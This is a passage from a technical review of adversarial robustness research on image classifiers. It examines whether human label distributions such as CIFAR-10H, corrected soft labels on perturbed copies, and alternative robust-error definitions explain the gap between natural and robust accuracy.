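- Soft labels should raise robust accuracy at equal natural accuracy in a fair test, which includes early stopping. But early stopping also limits memorisation, so a benefit that disappears with it could have come either from better labels or from general regularisation. Comparing the original soft labels with shuffled ones would help to tell these apart.

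## How ambiguous are the images, and do human label distributions help?

Chen and Lee's examples show that some images are ambiguous, but their argument also depends on how common such images are and whether better labels for them make a network harder to attack. Measuring ambiguity requires many independent judgements of the same image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected such judgements for the CIFAR-10 test set and then trained networks on them.

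### Fifty judgements per picture

Peterson and colleagues hired 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person sorted 200 pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After every 20 trials, they saw an obvious picture as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 511,400 judgements cover all 10,000 test pictures, with about 51 for each. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, uses each picture's vote shares as its soft label. If 46 of 51 people choose "truck" and five choose "automobile", the label is about 0.90 truck and 0.10 automobile.

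The number of ambiguous pictures depends on how much disagreement counts as ambiguity. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the pictures. But most of the disagreement is slight. The average entropy of the votes was 0.075, on a scale where 0 is a unanimous vote and 1 is an even split over all ten classes. A picture scores about 0.072 if 49 of its 51 annotators choose one class and the other two both choose another.

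A second measure compares the votes with the label that the dataset already has. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, define the label uncertainty of a picture with dataset label $c$ and vote shares $q$ as

$$u = 1 - q_c + \max_{i \neq c} q_i .$$

Label uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the dataset label and 1 if another class gets as many votes as the dataset label. It reaches 2 if everyone chooses the same other class, in which case the dataset label is almost certainly wrong. The vehicle with votes of (0.90, 0.10) and the label "truck" has a label uncertainty of 0.2.

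Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used a third criterion. To find the hardest images in CIFAR-10H, they selected 886 with a vote entropy of at least 0.25. The table lists the criteria in order of strictness.

| Criterion | Share of the 10,000 test pictures |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator disagrees with the others | 64.4% |
| Label uncertainty of 0.1 or more | under 20% |
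| Vote entropy of 0.25 or more | 8.9% |
| Label uncertainty above 0.7 | about 2% |

Peterson and colleagues give a figure in the same range, and most of the human uncertainty is in about 30% of the pictures. In the last row, more than a third of the annotators typically agree on a class other than the dataset's label. Zhang and Evans also report about 400 pictures with a label uncertainty above 1.2, which appear to be mislabelled, but that count cannot be right if only about 200 pictures exceed 0.7.

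The first premise holds for CIFAR-10 on these figures. Chen and Lee assumed in their simulation that 3% of the pictures were ambiguous. In one setting, they gave the second class a probability of 0.1 on those pictures, which is a label uncertainty of 0.2. The share of real pictures that are at least that uncertain could well be larger than 3%.

### What a divided vote means

A vote share isn't quite the true probability of a class, because annotators sometimes click the wrong button. If every image were clear and each annotator made a mistake 2% of the time, the chance that all 51 agree would be $0.98^{51}$, or about 36%, which is almost exactly the share of CIFAR-10H images with unanimous votes. A lone dissenting vote is therefore poor evidence that an image is ambiguous. But mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, because Singh and Pakrashi found that minority votes tend to fall on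 similar classes, such as dog for cat and horse for deer.

The performance of ordinary networks supports this reading. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks on the usual one-hot CIFAR-10 labels. On 5,044 test pictures, the annotators disagreed but all eight networks gave the same answer. That answer was wrong for only eight of the pictures, so their classes were evidently fairly clear.

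Votes can also understate ambiguity. If every annotator thinks a picture is 51% likely to be a truck and 49% likely to be an automobile, they all vote "truck" and the soft label becomes one-hot. Collins and colleagues therefore asked 248 people for probabilities. Each person named the most likely class and gave its probability, could add a second class, and marked the classes the picture definitely did not show. About six people judged each of 1,000 pictures, most of them from the hard set of 886. The resulting labels, called CIFAR-10S, resemble the votes but differ considerably, with a correlation of about 0.60 between the entropies of the two sets.

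Collecting probabilities from six annotators took more time in total than collecting single votes from 51. A full set of answers took a median of 32 seconds per picture, against 1.8 seconds for a single vote, so the totals are 192 seconds per picture for the probabilities and about 92 for the votes.

Both groups of annotators saw enlarged, smoothed copies of the pictures, which Collins and colleagues say reduces the ambiguity. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so a network that receives the original 32 by 32 pixels has no less than the annotators did, but people may find the enlarged copy much easier to recognise. Human votes therefore reflect how people see these pictures under particular viewing conditions, and only estimate the true label distribution.

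### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

These shares may not hold for other datasets. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree and partly because many of its pictures are close to the boundary between two classes. They expected people to make so few errors on sharp pictures whose classes don't overlap that a small number of votes would reveal little.

ImageNet's pictures are sharp, but some of its classes overlap, such as the two for sunglasses. Its ambiguity probably comes less from poor visibility than from the list of classes and from pictures with several objects. CIFAR-100 has the low resolution of CIFAR-10 and ten times as many classes, many of them similar, so people should disagree about its pictures more often. How much more often has to be measured, which would be hard with the method of Collins and colleagues, who doubt that annotators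 could mark every impossible class on a list of hundreds or thousands.

### Can a network stand in for the annotators?

Human votes are expensive, so Chen and Lee use the softened output of a normally trained network instead. This substitute works only if the network's output is uncertain for the same images that people are unsure about. Singh and Pakrashi found a weak relationship between the two. For their eight networks, the rank correlation between output entropy and vote entropy was between 0.24 and 0.35. They cite an earlier study by Mendes and colleagues that also found a weak correlation, on data that included ImageNet.

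Some of this weakness must come from the human votes, since accidental mislabeling distorts the ranking of the many images with only one or two dissenting votes. But the networks' predictions also fail to reflect human disagreement that is too large to be accidental. All eight networks agree on 83.5% of the images, which span the full range of human disagreement.

Peterson and colleagues tested the substitute more directly, by measuring the cross-entropy between a network's output and the human votes. The averaged output of eight normally trained networks scored 0.41. A single wide residual network that was also trained on human votes for other pictures scored 0.27. Dividing the logits by a temperature might bring the average closer to the votes, but it would not change which class any single network ranks second.

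### Clean accuracy after training on human labels

CIFAR-10H covers only the CIFAR-10 test set, so Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures from scratch on 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures and measured accuracy on the 50,000 training pictures. Average accuracy was 83.5% with one-hot labels and 84.5% with human votes. On pictures that differed more from the training data, such as ibexes in place of deer, human votes raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. Every architecture did better with human votes on every test set.

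The votes may have helped because they described individual pictures or because they were soft. To test this, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on the 50,000 ordinary training pictures and then fine-tuned them with different kinds of labels. One kind was a class average, which gave every cat picture, for example, the average vote for cats, so there were only ten different soft labels. The table below shows cross-entropies for a VGG, an older convolutional network, where lower is better. The last column uses a separate test set of about 2,000 pictures with ordinary labels, which other researchers had assembled to resemble CIFAR-10.

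| Labels for fine-tuning | Against votes on held-out pictures | Against ordinary labels on the separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Class average of the votes | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Each picture's own votes | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Individual votes were clearly better for predicting what people would say about a new picture. For predicting its ordinary label, class averages gave nearly all the benefit, and in another architecture, PyramidNet, they did slightly better than individual votes (0.32 against 0.34). Recording the general similarity of cats and dogs seems to have mattered more than identifying the particular cats that look like dogs. Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from human labels in these runs, which started from well-trained networks, but they don't report a gain.

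Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, asked whether the soft label has to appear in the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on the other 2,000. One version used the vote shares as soft labels. Another drew a new one-hot label for each picture at the start of every epoch, with the vote shares as probabilities. The two have the same expected loss, as the earlier derivation for randomly drawn labels implies. The table gives averages over ten runs and includes mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion.

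| Training labels | Clean accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy against held-out votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (one-hot) | 85.70 | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 85.90 | 0.626 |
| Vote shares (soft) | 86.87 | 0.510 |
| New one-hot draw every epoch | 86.95 | 0.505 |
| Mixup | 88.24 | 0.553 |

The soft labels and the fresh draws performed equally well. Both were a little over one point more accurate than the majority vote, which agrees with the gain Peterson and colleagues found, although single runs also vary by about a point. Label smoothing gained almost nothing. Mixup, which uses no human votes, had the highest accuracy, so a general regulariser can improve clean accuracy more than human label distributions do.

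A further test supports the idea that one-hot labels do harm when a network memorises them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label fixed for longer before drawing again. The cross-entropy rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546 with a draw every five epochs, 0.605 every ten and 0.669 every fifty. The labels in all four cases were one-hot and came from the same distribution, so the cases differed only in how long the network could fit a single draw.

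They also shuffled the vote distributions among all the pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%. This shows little about ambiguity, because most pictures then received the label of a different class. Shuffling within each class would have kept the labels broadly right while removing the information about individual pictures.

In the experiments, replacing one-hot labels with human label distributions consistently raised clean accuracy by about one point in normal training on a small dataset. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 7.59 points, and these results don't show how much of that drop human label distributions would recover.

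### Resistance to attack

Peterson and colleagues, who claim robustness in their paper's title, attacked their fine-tuned networks using the single-step fast gradient sign method with a limit of 4/255, half the customary 8/255. None of the networks had adversarial training. Averaged over the eight architectures, accuracy under this attack was about 21% with one-hot labels and 25% with human labels. Five of the eight architectures did better with human labels. The wide residual network improved from 24% to 35%, while PyramidNet fell from 22% to 19%.

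Without adversarial training, accuracy against PGD at the same limit fell to 0% with one-hot labels and to 1% with human labels. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD at twice that limit.

Peterson and colleagues put more weight on the loss. After the single-step attack, the networks trained with human labels had roughly half the cross-entropy of the others, and their loss rose more slowly under PGD. They concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack. But a less confident network has a smaller loss on its mistakes, and rescaling the logits can reduce its confidence without changing any prediction. Soft labels reduce confidence, so they would lower the loss under attack even if they didn't improve robustness.

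Collins and colleagues have the same problem, because they report only the loss after a single-step attack with a limit of 4. They trained three normal architectures from scratch on about 7,000 pictures and changed the labels of 900 of them, nearly all ambiguous. They also tried PGD but left it out because the results were unstable. Their comparison is still useful because it includes labels without any information about the picture:

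| Labels for the 900 pictures | Loss after the attack, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One-hot | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform over the classes | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| Human votes (CIFAR-10H) | 8.8 ± 1.8 |
| Human probabilities (CIFAR-10S) | 8.9 ± 1.6 |

Uniform labels achieved nearly four fifths of the reduction that human votes did. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. If human labels do help here, most of the measured effect requires only that the labels be soft, without any information from human votes.

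The number of annotators made a clearer difference. Collins and colleagues also trained networks on one person's answer at a time. The loss after the attack was 8.6 when they drew each answer from the whole pool of about 51 votes, 14.2 when the pool contained two votes, and 19.2 when it contained one, so that the network was trained on the same person's vote throughout. This matches what Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found for labels that stay fixed, but they did not attack their networks, and Collins and colleagues again measured loss in normally trained networks.

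### Where robust networks make their mistakes

Zhang and Evans found that the images that robust networks trained on ordinary labels misclassify without any attack are, on average, ones people are less certain about. For the leading RobustBench models of the time, the average label uncertainty of these images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Yet a picture has a label uncertainty of 0.2 when 90% of the annotators agree with its label, so with an average of 0.2, most of these mistakes must be on pictures that people find fairly clear. Normally trained networks show the same tendency, and for both kinds the label uncertainty of the mistakes rises as the network becomes more accurate. A less accurate network therefore makes its additional mistakes mainly on clearer pictures. If that also holds between a normal network and its adversarially trained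 counterpart, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy mostly on pictures that people label with confidence. This would fit Sanyal and colleagues' finding that robust training fails on unusual but correctly labelled pictures.

Zhang and Evans then let a robust network, the WRN-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, abstain on the images with the highest label uncertainty. Excluding the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7 raised its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. The gap between the two narrowed only slightly, from 30.2 to 29.9 points.

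These percentages imply that, of the roughly 200 excluded pictures, the network classified about 120 correctly without an attack and about 30 under attack. That is a gap of about 45 points, so ambiguous pictures are easier to attack than others. But there are so few of them that they account for only about 8% of the network's clean errors and 4% of its failures under attack.

Zhang and Evans consider abstention a promising way to improve robustness, and the network did come close to the largest gain that leaving out 2% of the images could bring. But a deployed system would have no human votes for a new image, so it would have to estimate the uncertainty itself. The weak correlations that Singh and Pakrashi reported suggest that the network's own confidence would be a poor guide to that uncertainty.

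### An estimated ceiling on robust accuracy

Zhang and Evans also used label uncertainty to estimate the highest robust accuracy that a classifier could reach. Their method starts from the set $E$ of pictures that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker succeeds on every picture within reach of $E$, a larger set written $E_\epsilon$. A classifier with a clean error of at least $\alpha$ is therefore most robust if its errors lie close together, or far from other pictures, so that as few pictures as possible are within reach of them:

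$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \min_{E}\; \mu(E_\epsilon) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(E) \ge \alpha ,\;\; u(E) \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of pictures in a set and $u(E)$ is the average label uncertainty in $E$. Earlier work used only the condition on $\alpha$, which allows the errors to lie anywhere, even deep inside a class where no realistic network would make them. Zhang and Evans added the second condition, with $\gamma = 0.17$, to match the errors of real networks.

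For CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a clean error of at least 8%, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy is about 82%. Without the condition on uncertainty, it is about 90%. The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy with a clean error of about 8%. The current leader has 73.71% robust accuracy with a clean error of 6.32%, and the ceiling is higher at that smaller clean error.

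The true ceiling may be higher than 82%. Zhang and Evans searched for the best set $E$ by covering pictures with boxes one at a time, using half of the 10,000 test pictures, and a better search might find a set with fewer pictures within reach. The estimate also takes the clean error as given, so it doesn't contradict the argument of Yang and colleagues that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Such a classifier would make no clean errors, and the condition on $\alpha$ would exclude it.

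Taken at face value, the calculation implies that a network at the ceiling would have 92% natural and 82% robust accuracy, a gap of ten points. The leader's gap is 19.97 points, so the calculation leaves room for considerable improvement, but it doesn't show whether that would come from better labels, more data or something else.

### A limit on accuracy or a fault in the label

The blurred vehicle from earlier is a truck with probability 0.9. If the test labels for such pictures are random draws, one in ten is "automobile", so the best possible classifier answers "truck" every time and is wrong about one in ten. This error rate, called the Bayes error, depends only on the pictures and the test labels, so a network trained on perfect soft labels has the same limit as one trained on one-hot labels.

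This limit is very small for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best normally trained model in Bunzel's comparison has 99.50% accuracy, so the Bayes error is unlikely to be much more than half a percentage point. The average drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is about fifteen times as large.

Under attack the limit is higher, because an attacker can also exploit pictures that are clear enough to classify but close to a boundary. In CIFAR-10H, fewer than 20% of the test pictures have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more. The network of Carmon and colleagues fails on 40.5% of the test pictures under attack, so even if all the uncertain pictures were impossible to defend, more than half of its failures would be on pictures with almost no human disagreement.

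A one-hot label on an ambiguous training image may instead shift the decision boundary and cause errors on clear test images nearby. Leaving ambiguous images out of the test set cannot reveal these errors, so the abstention experiment does not rule them out. Detecting them requires adversarially training one model on human labels and another on one-hot labels, with everything else equal, and testing both with AutoAttack. Peterson, Collins, Gheibi and their colleagues all used normal training in their experiments.

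The missing comparison could be run on CIFAR-10H, though with two difficulties. The dataset has only 10,000 images, while adversarial training overfits even on 50,000, and those images are the usual test set. Swapping the training and test sets, as Peterson and colleagues did, would solve the second problem. Their class-averaged labels would serve as a control, since they are about as soft as the labels for individual images but don't show which images are ambiguous.

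## Does the adversarial perturbation make the inherited label wrong?

Human disagreement about clean pictures accounts for only a small share of the failures under attack on CIFAR-10. But a second version of the label argument applies even if every clean picture has the right label. In adversarial training, the perturbed copy of a picture keeps the original's label. If the perturbation makes a correctly labeled cat look more like a dog, the label "cat" can be wrong for the copy.

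The inherited label can be wrong in two ways. If the perturbation moves some probability from "cat" to "dog" but "cat" remains the more probable class, the one-hot label "cat" only overstates the certainty. If "dog" becomes the more probable class, the label itself is incorrect.

Whether a perturbation changes a picture's true class affects how robustness should be defined. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes two definitions. Under one, a classifier is robust at a picture only if it assigns every perturbed copy in the surrounding box to that copy's own true class. Under the other, it has to classify the original correctly and give the same answer throughout the box. Adversarial training and AutoAttack use the second definition. The two agree as long as no permitted perturbation changes the true class.

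### From a shifted distribution to label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) tried to prove in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that inherited labels must be partly wrong. They measured the shift in label probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.15) is 0.1.

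They begin with an ideal case, in which the attacker has a perfect classifier whose output $f(x)$ is the true label distribution. The attack takes a single step in the direction that lowers the probability $f_y(x)$ of the labelled class fastest. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The step lowers $f_y$ by roughly the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ times the slope of $f_y$ at the picture.
2. At a picture whose class is certain, $f_y$ is at its maximum and the slope is zero. Further away the slope builds up, at a rate of at least $\sigma_m$, the smallest curvature of $f_y$.
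3. The probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so a picture with probability $f_y(x)$ is at least $(1-f_y(x))/L$ away from certainty. Its slope is therefore at least $\sigma_m(1-f_y(x))/L$.

Half of the resulting fall in $f_y$ is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the true distributions of the picture and its perturbed copy:

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-f_y(x))\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M .$$

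The last term, with the largest curvature $\sigma_M$, allows for the slope changing along the way.

The inherited label ignores this shift. Dong and colleagues define label noise as the share of training pictures whose assigned label differs from the true label, where the true label is itself a draw from the true distribution. They assume that the clean labels contain no errors in this sense. Averaging over $N$ perturbed training pictures then gives their main theorem, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

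$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

$q$ is the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean pictures. The sampling term at the end is small, about 0.006 for 50,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$. The guaranteed noise grows with the clean pictures' ambiguity, $1-q$, and with the perturbation limit, at least while that limit is small.

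### Where the theorem stops

If every clean label is certain, $q$ is 1 and the first term vanishes. The right-hand side is then negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any label noise. The proof therefore needs some clean images to be ambiguous, although this version of the argument was meant to work without that. On CIFAR-10, $1-q$ is small because most human disagreement is slight.

The curvature condition is harder to accept. The theorem requires $\sigma_m$, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of $f_y$, to be positive, so the probability must curve upwards in every direction. It can't do so at the picture where the class is certain, because the probability is at its maximum there. Reading $\sigma_m$ as the size of the curvature, whatever its sign, avoids the contradiction. But the probability would still have to curve in all 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR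 picture can change, and many of those changes, such as a slightly different shade of background, hardly affect the class.

A real attacker uses the network being trained instead of a perfect classifier. Dong and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by showing that an adversarially trained network approximates the true label distribution. The proof sorts the training pictures into groups of near neighbours and averages the labels within each group. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bound falls below 1, the largest possible distance, only if a group contains at least 19 pictures. It falls to 0.1 only with more than 1,800. Groups that large would have to cover a wide area, and a second error term grows with their width. We can therefore conclude little from the extension about a dataset of 50,000 photographs, and Dong and colleagues list the quality of the approximation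 as a limitation.

They illustrate the theorem with many identical pictures that have a one-hot true label, and an attack that moves 10% of the probability to other classes. If annotators relabelled the perturbed copies, about 10% would get a different label, but all of them keep the old one. A 10% shift is thus equivalent to at least 10% wrong labels. However, the theorem guarantees nothing when the clean pictures' true labels are one-hot, as they are here, so the 10% is an assumption.

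Noise of this kind also differs from ordinary labelling errors. If annotators mislabel 10% of a set of clear cat pictures, the true class probabilities are (1, 0) and the labels average (0.9, 0.1). In the example, the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and every label is (1, 0). The total variation distance is the same in both cases, but every label in the example still matches the most probable class. Like majority-vote labels, such labels make a network overconfident without moving the ideal decision boundary. Similar images get conflicting labels only where perturbed cats and perturbed dogs look alike.

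### Overfitting on a fixed set of attacked pictures

Regardless of the proof's merits, the idea leads to predictions about robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. Fitting wrong labels makes a network's predictions depend more on the particular examples in its training set, so wrong inherited labels should cause overfitting even under ordinary training.

Dong and colleagues tested this with a WRN-28-5 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each image once using an adversarially trained network, kept those perturbations fixed, and trained a new network normally on the perturbed images. The new network overfitted markedly when the perturbations were 16/255, but not when they used the unperturbed images or replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a size they chose to make the test errors comparable.

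The experiment shows that the attack doesn't have to keep changing to cause the effect, and the noise control shows that disturbing the pictures is not enough to cause it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because an adversarial perturbation is a structured pattern that pushes a network towards a particular wrong class. A network may overfit to such patterns for reasons unrelated to how a person would label the result. A more direct test would keep the attacked pictures fixed and change only their labels.

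In two further experiments, which used adversarial training itself, overfitting disappeared when the perturbation limit was small, and also at the full 8/255 when the training set contained only the pictures that were easiest for an ensemble of networks to classify. Both results are consistent with the theorem, in which noise depends on $\epsilon$ and on $1-q$. They are also consistent with simpler explanations, since a weak attack and easy pictures both leave less to memorise.

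The robust test error of a WRN-28-5 fell, rose, and then began to fall again after more than 1,000 epochs. This pattern is called double descent, and in normal training it often requires a good deal of label noise. Dong and colleagues therefore see robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent.

### Correcting the inherited labels

If the inherited labels are wrong, better ones should help. Dong and colleagues first trained a network adversarially in the usual way, then used it to relabel the perturbed copies for a second network of the same architecture. The new label mixes the first network's output at temperature $T$ with the old one-hot label:

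$$\text{label for } x' \;=\; \lambda\, f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\, y .$$

They chose $T$ and $\lambda$ to minimise the cross-entropy on attacked validation images, which gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ on CIFAR-10. The table shows AutoAttack results for a pre-activation ResNet-18. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Label on perturbed copy | Natural, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Natural, last epoch (%) | Robust, last epoch (%) |
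|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one-hot | 82.67 | 47.35 | 84.91 | 41.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrected | 84.26 | 49.05 | 84.47 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | one-hot | 57.33 | 24.79 | 57.42 | 19.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrected | 58.80 | 26.36 | 59.05 | 26.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | one-hot | 47.72 | 17.20 | 47.62 | 15.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | corrected | 47.46 | 18.29 | 47.56 | 18.39 |

The correction almost eliminates robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy at the last epoch by more than seven points. Compared with early stopping, which is the fairer comparison, it raises robust accuracy by 1.70 points and natural accuracy by 1.59, so the gap between them at the best checkpoint barely changes, from 35.32 to 35.21 points.

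The one-hot rows also show why this theory explains the clean-accuracy drop poorly. While the network overfits on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy falls by almost six points, but its natural accuracy rises by more than two. If label noise causes the overfitting, it harms only robust accuracy. The correction adds 1.59 points, about a fifth of the average 7.59-point drop in Bunzel's comparison.

TRADES never applies the label to the perturbed copy, so if inherited labels were the problem, it should overfit less than plain adversarial training and gain less from the correction. It does both. Its robust accuracy fell by 2.97 points between the best checkpoint and the last, about half as much as in plain adversarial training. The correction raised its best robust accuracy only from 48.50% to 48.75%, while natural accuracy fell from 82.79% to 82.44%. The overfitting that remains in TRADES must have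 another cause or come indirectly from the labels on the clean pictures.

The gains in plain adversarial training could still come from distillation, because the corrected labels are another network's outputs. Training on such outputs can regularise a network whether or not they are more accurate than the original labels. The settings do matter, since with a fixed temperature of 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 48.76% to 46.33%. Dong and colleagues chose their values by how well the labels predicted the classes of validation pictures. This gives some support to the idea that the labels' accuracy matters and not just their softness, although the validation pictures had inherited labels too.

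### Letting the target vary within the box

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, put the fault in the definition of robust error. With $q(x)$ for the true label distribution and $p(x)$ for the network's output, the usual training objective and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, are

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\right], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)\right].$$

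SCORE changes only the target, using the one for the perturbed picture $x'$ instead of the original $x$. Suppose that a vehicle is a truck with probability 0.9 and that within the box this probability falls as low as 0.7. A network that outputs the true probability everywhere has a usual robust error of 0.116, while one that outputs 0.9 everywhere has an error of zero. With SCORE, the first network has an error of zero and the second has an error of 0.154. The usual objective therefore penalises correct probabilities, which Pang and colleagues consider one of the essential reasons for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

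In a toy problem with a single input feature and 60,000 examples, a network trained on the usual objective learned a curve flatter than the true one, while a network trained on SCORE nearly matched it. This was possible because the true distribution was known. For photographs it is unknown, and attempts to estimate how it changes from pixel to pixel were too noisy to use.

Pang and colleagues therefore turned to a bound. If a proper distance $D$ replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both objectives, then

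$$\left|R_{\text{usual}} - C\right| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} D\big(q(x), q(x')\big)\right].$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the true distribution varies within the box. Early in training, reducing the usual error also reduces the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error is below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower limit, so the network must move away from the true distribution. In a toy run, SCORE began to rise at about that point, when the usual error reached 0.12. This account resembles Dong and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting, and needs no assumption about curvature. But nobody can compute $C$ for CIFAR-10, so the bound cannot show whether the usual error of real networks ever falls below $C$.

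The practical method is much simpler than the theory. It replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Loss | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46 | 48.39 | 34.07 |
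| Adversarial training | squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 | 32.72 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | KL divergence | 81.47 | 49.14 | 32.33 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 | 34.06 |

With squared error, plain adversarial training gains a point of robust accuracy, and TRADES gains two points of natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a million generated images and a WRN-28-10, an earlier recipe reached 85.97% natural and 60.73% robust accuracy, while squared error with $\beta = 4$ reached 88.10% and 61.51% in half as many epochs. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised natural accuracy from 59.18% to 62.08% and robust accuracy from 30.81% to 31.40%. Part of the improvement in natural accuracy comes from the choice of $\beta$, because squared error with $\beta = 6$ reached only 86.64% on CIFAR-10.

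None of these networks had a target that varied within the box. Plain adversarial training still compared the output for the perturbed copy with the original's one-hot label, but the penalty for disagreement changed. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the labelled class approaches zero, while squared error cannot exceed 2, so a copy with a badly wrong label has less influence on the network under squared error. That fits the label explanation, but squared error would also reduce the influence of a copy that is correctly labelled but hard to classify. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the loss function than for the theory behind it.

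Pang and colleagues also make a milder claim than "the label is wrong". They assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the box and only the probabilities vary. If so, robust accuracy can be measured as usual, and a network that matched the true distribution everywhere would get the best possible score.

### Weakening perturbations that change the class

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that a perturbed picture keeps its class. It defines an oracle that gives every picture its true class, then splits the adversarial training loss into one part for perturbed copies that keep their true class and another for copies whose true class the attack has changed. The second part amounts to training on wrong labels. Huang and colleagues think this explains why natural accuracy falls so sharply when the perturbation limit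 is large.

Their remedy is to change the images instead of the labels. During training, a second network produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which scales the perturbation at that pixel. This network is trained to keep the classifier's output close to its output under the full attack while keeping the original class recognisable. On MNIST, the masks mostly reduced the perturbation on the digit and left it strong on the background.

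For a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the strength of the second aim determined the result. The last column uses the C&W attack, here a version of PGD whose loss is the difference between the correct class's output and the highest output among the wrong classes.

| Training | Natural accuracy (%) | Accuracy against 100-step PGD (%) | Accuracy against C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
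| Calibrated, weight 0.05 | 84.2 | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| Calibrated, weight 0.3 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 48.8 |

With the smaller weight, robust accuracy improves by 2.6 points against PGD but only 0.4 against C&W, so much of the improvement depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which might reduce the improvement further. With the larger weight, natural accuracy is five points higher and robust accuracy about two points lower. Removing the mask clearly lowered natural accuracy, so the mask accounts for at least part of the gain.

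But the method uses the classifier in training, rather than an oracle, to determine whether the original class is still recognisable. The mask therefore weakens any perturbation that makes the classifier fail, whether or not the true class has changed. Wang, Ye and colleagues recovered natural accuracy by attacking pictures near the boundary less strongly, but their experiment has the same ambiguity. People would have to look at the perturbed pictures to establish whether the class has really changed.

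### Perturbations that change the class for people

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this for handwritten digits. They looked for small perturbations that change the true class but not the network's prediction, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples do the reverse.

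Such examples exist because pixel differences are a poor measure of what people see. A small change in the right place can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger one elsewhere leaves it a 3. If the perturbation limit is too small to turn the 3 into a 5, the network may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit a 3. If the limit is larger, a network that resists every permitted perturbation will classify the new 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

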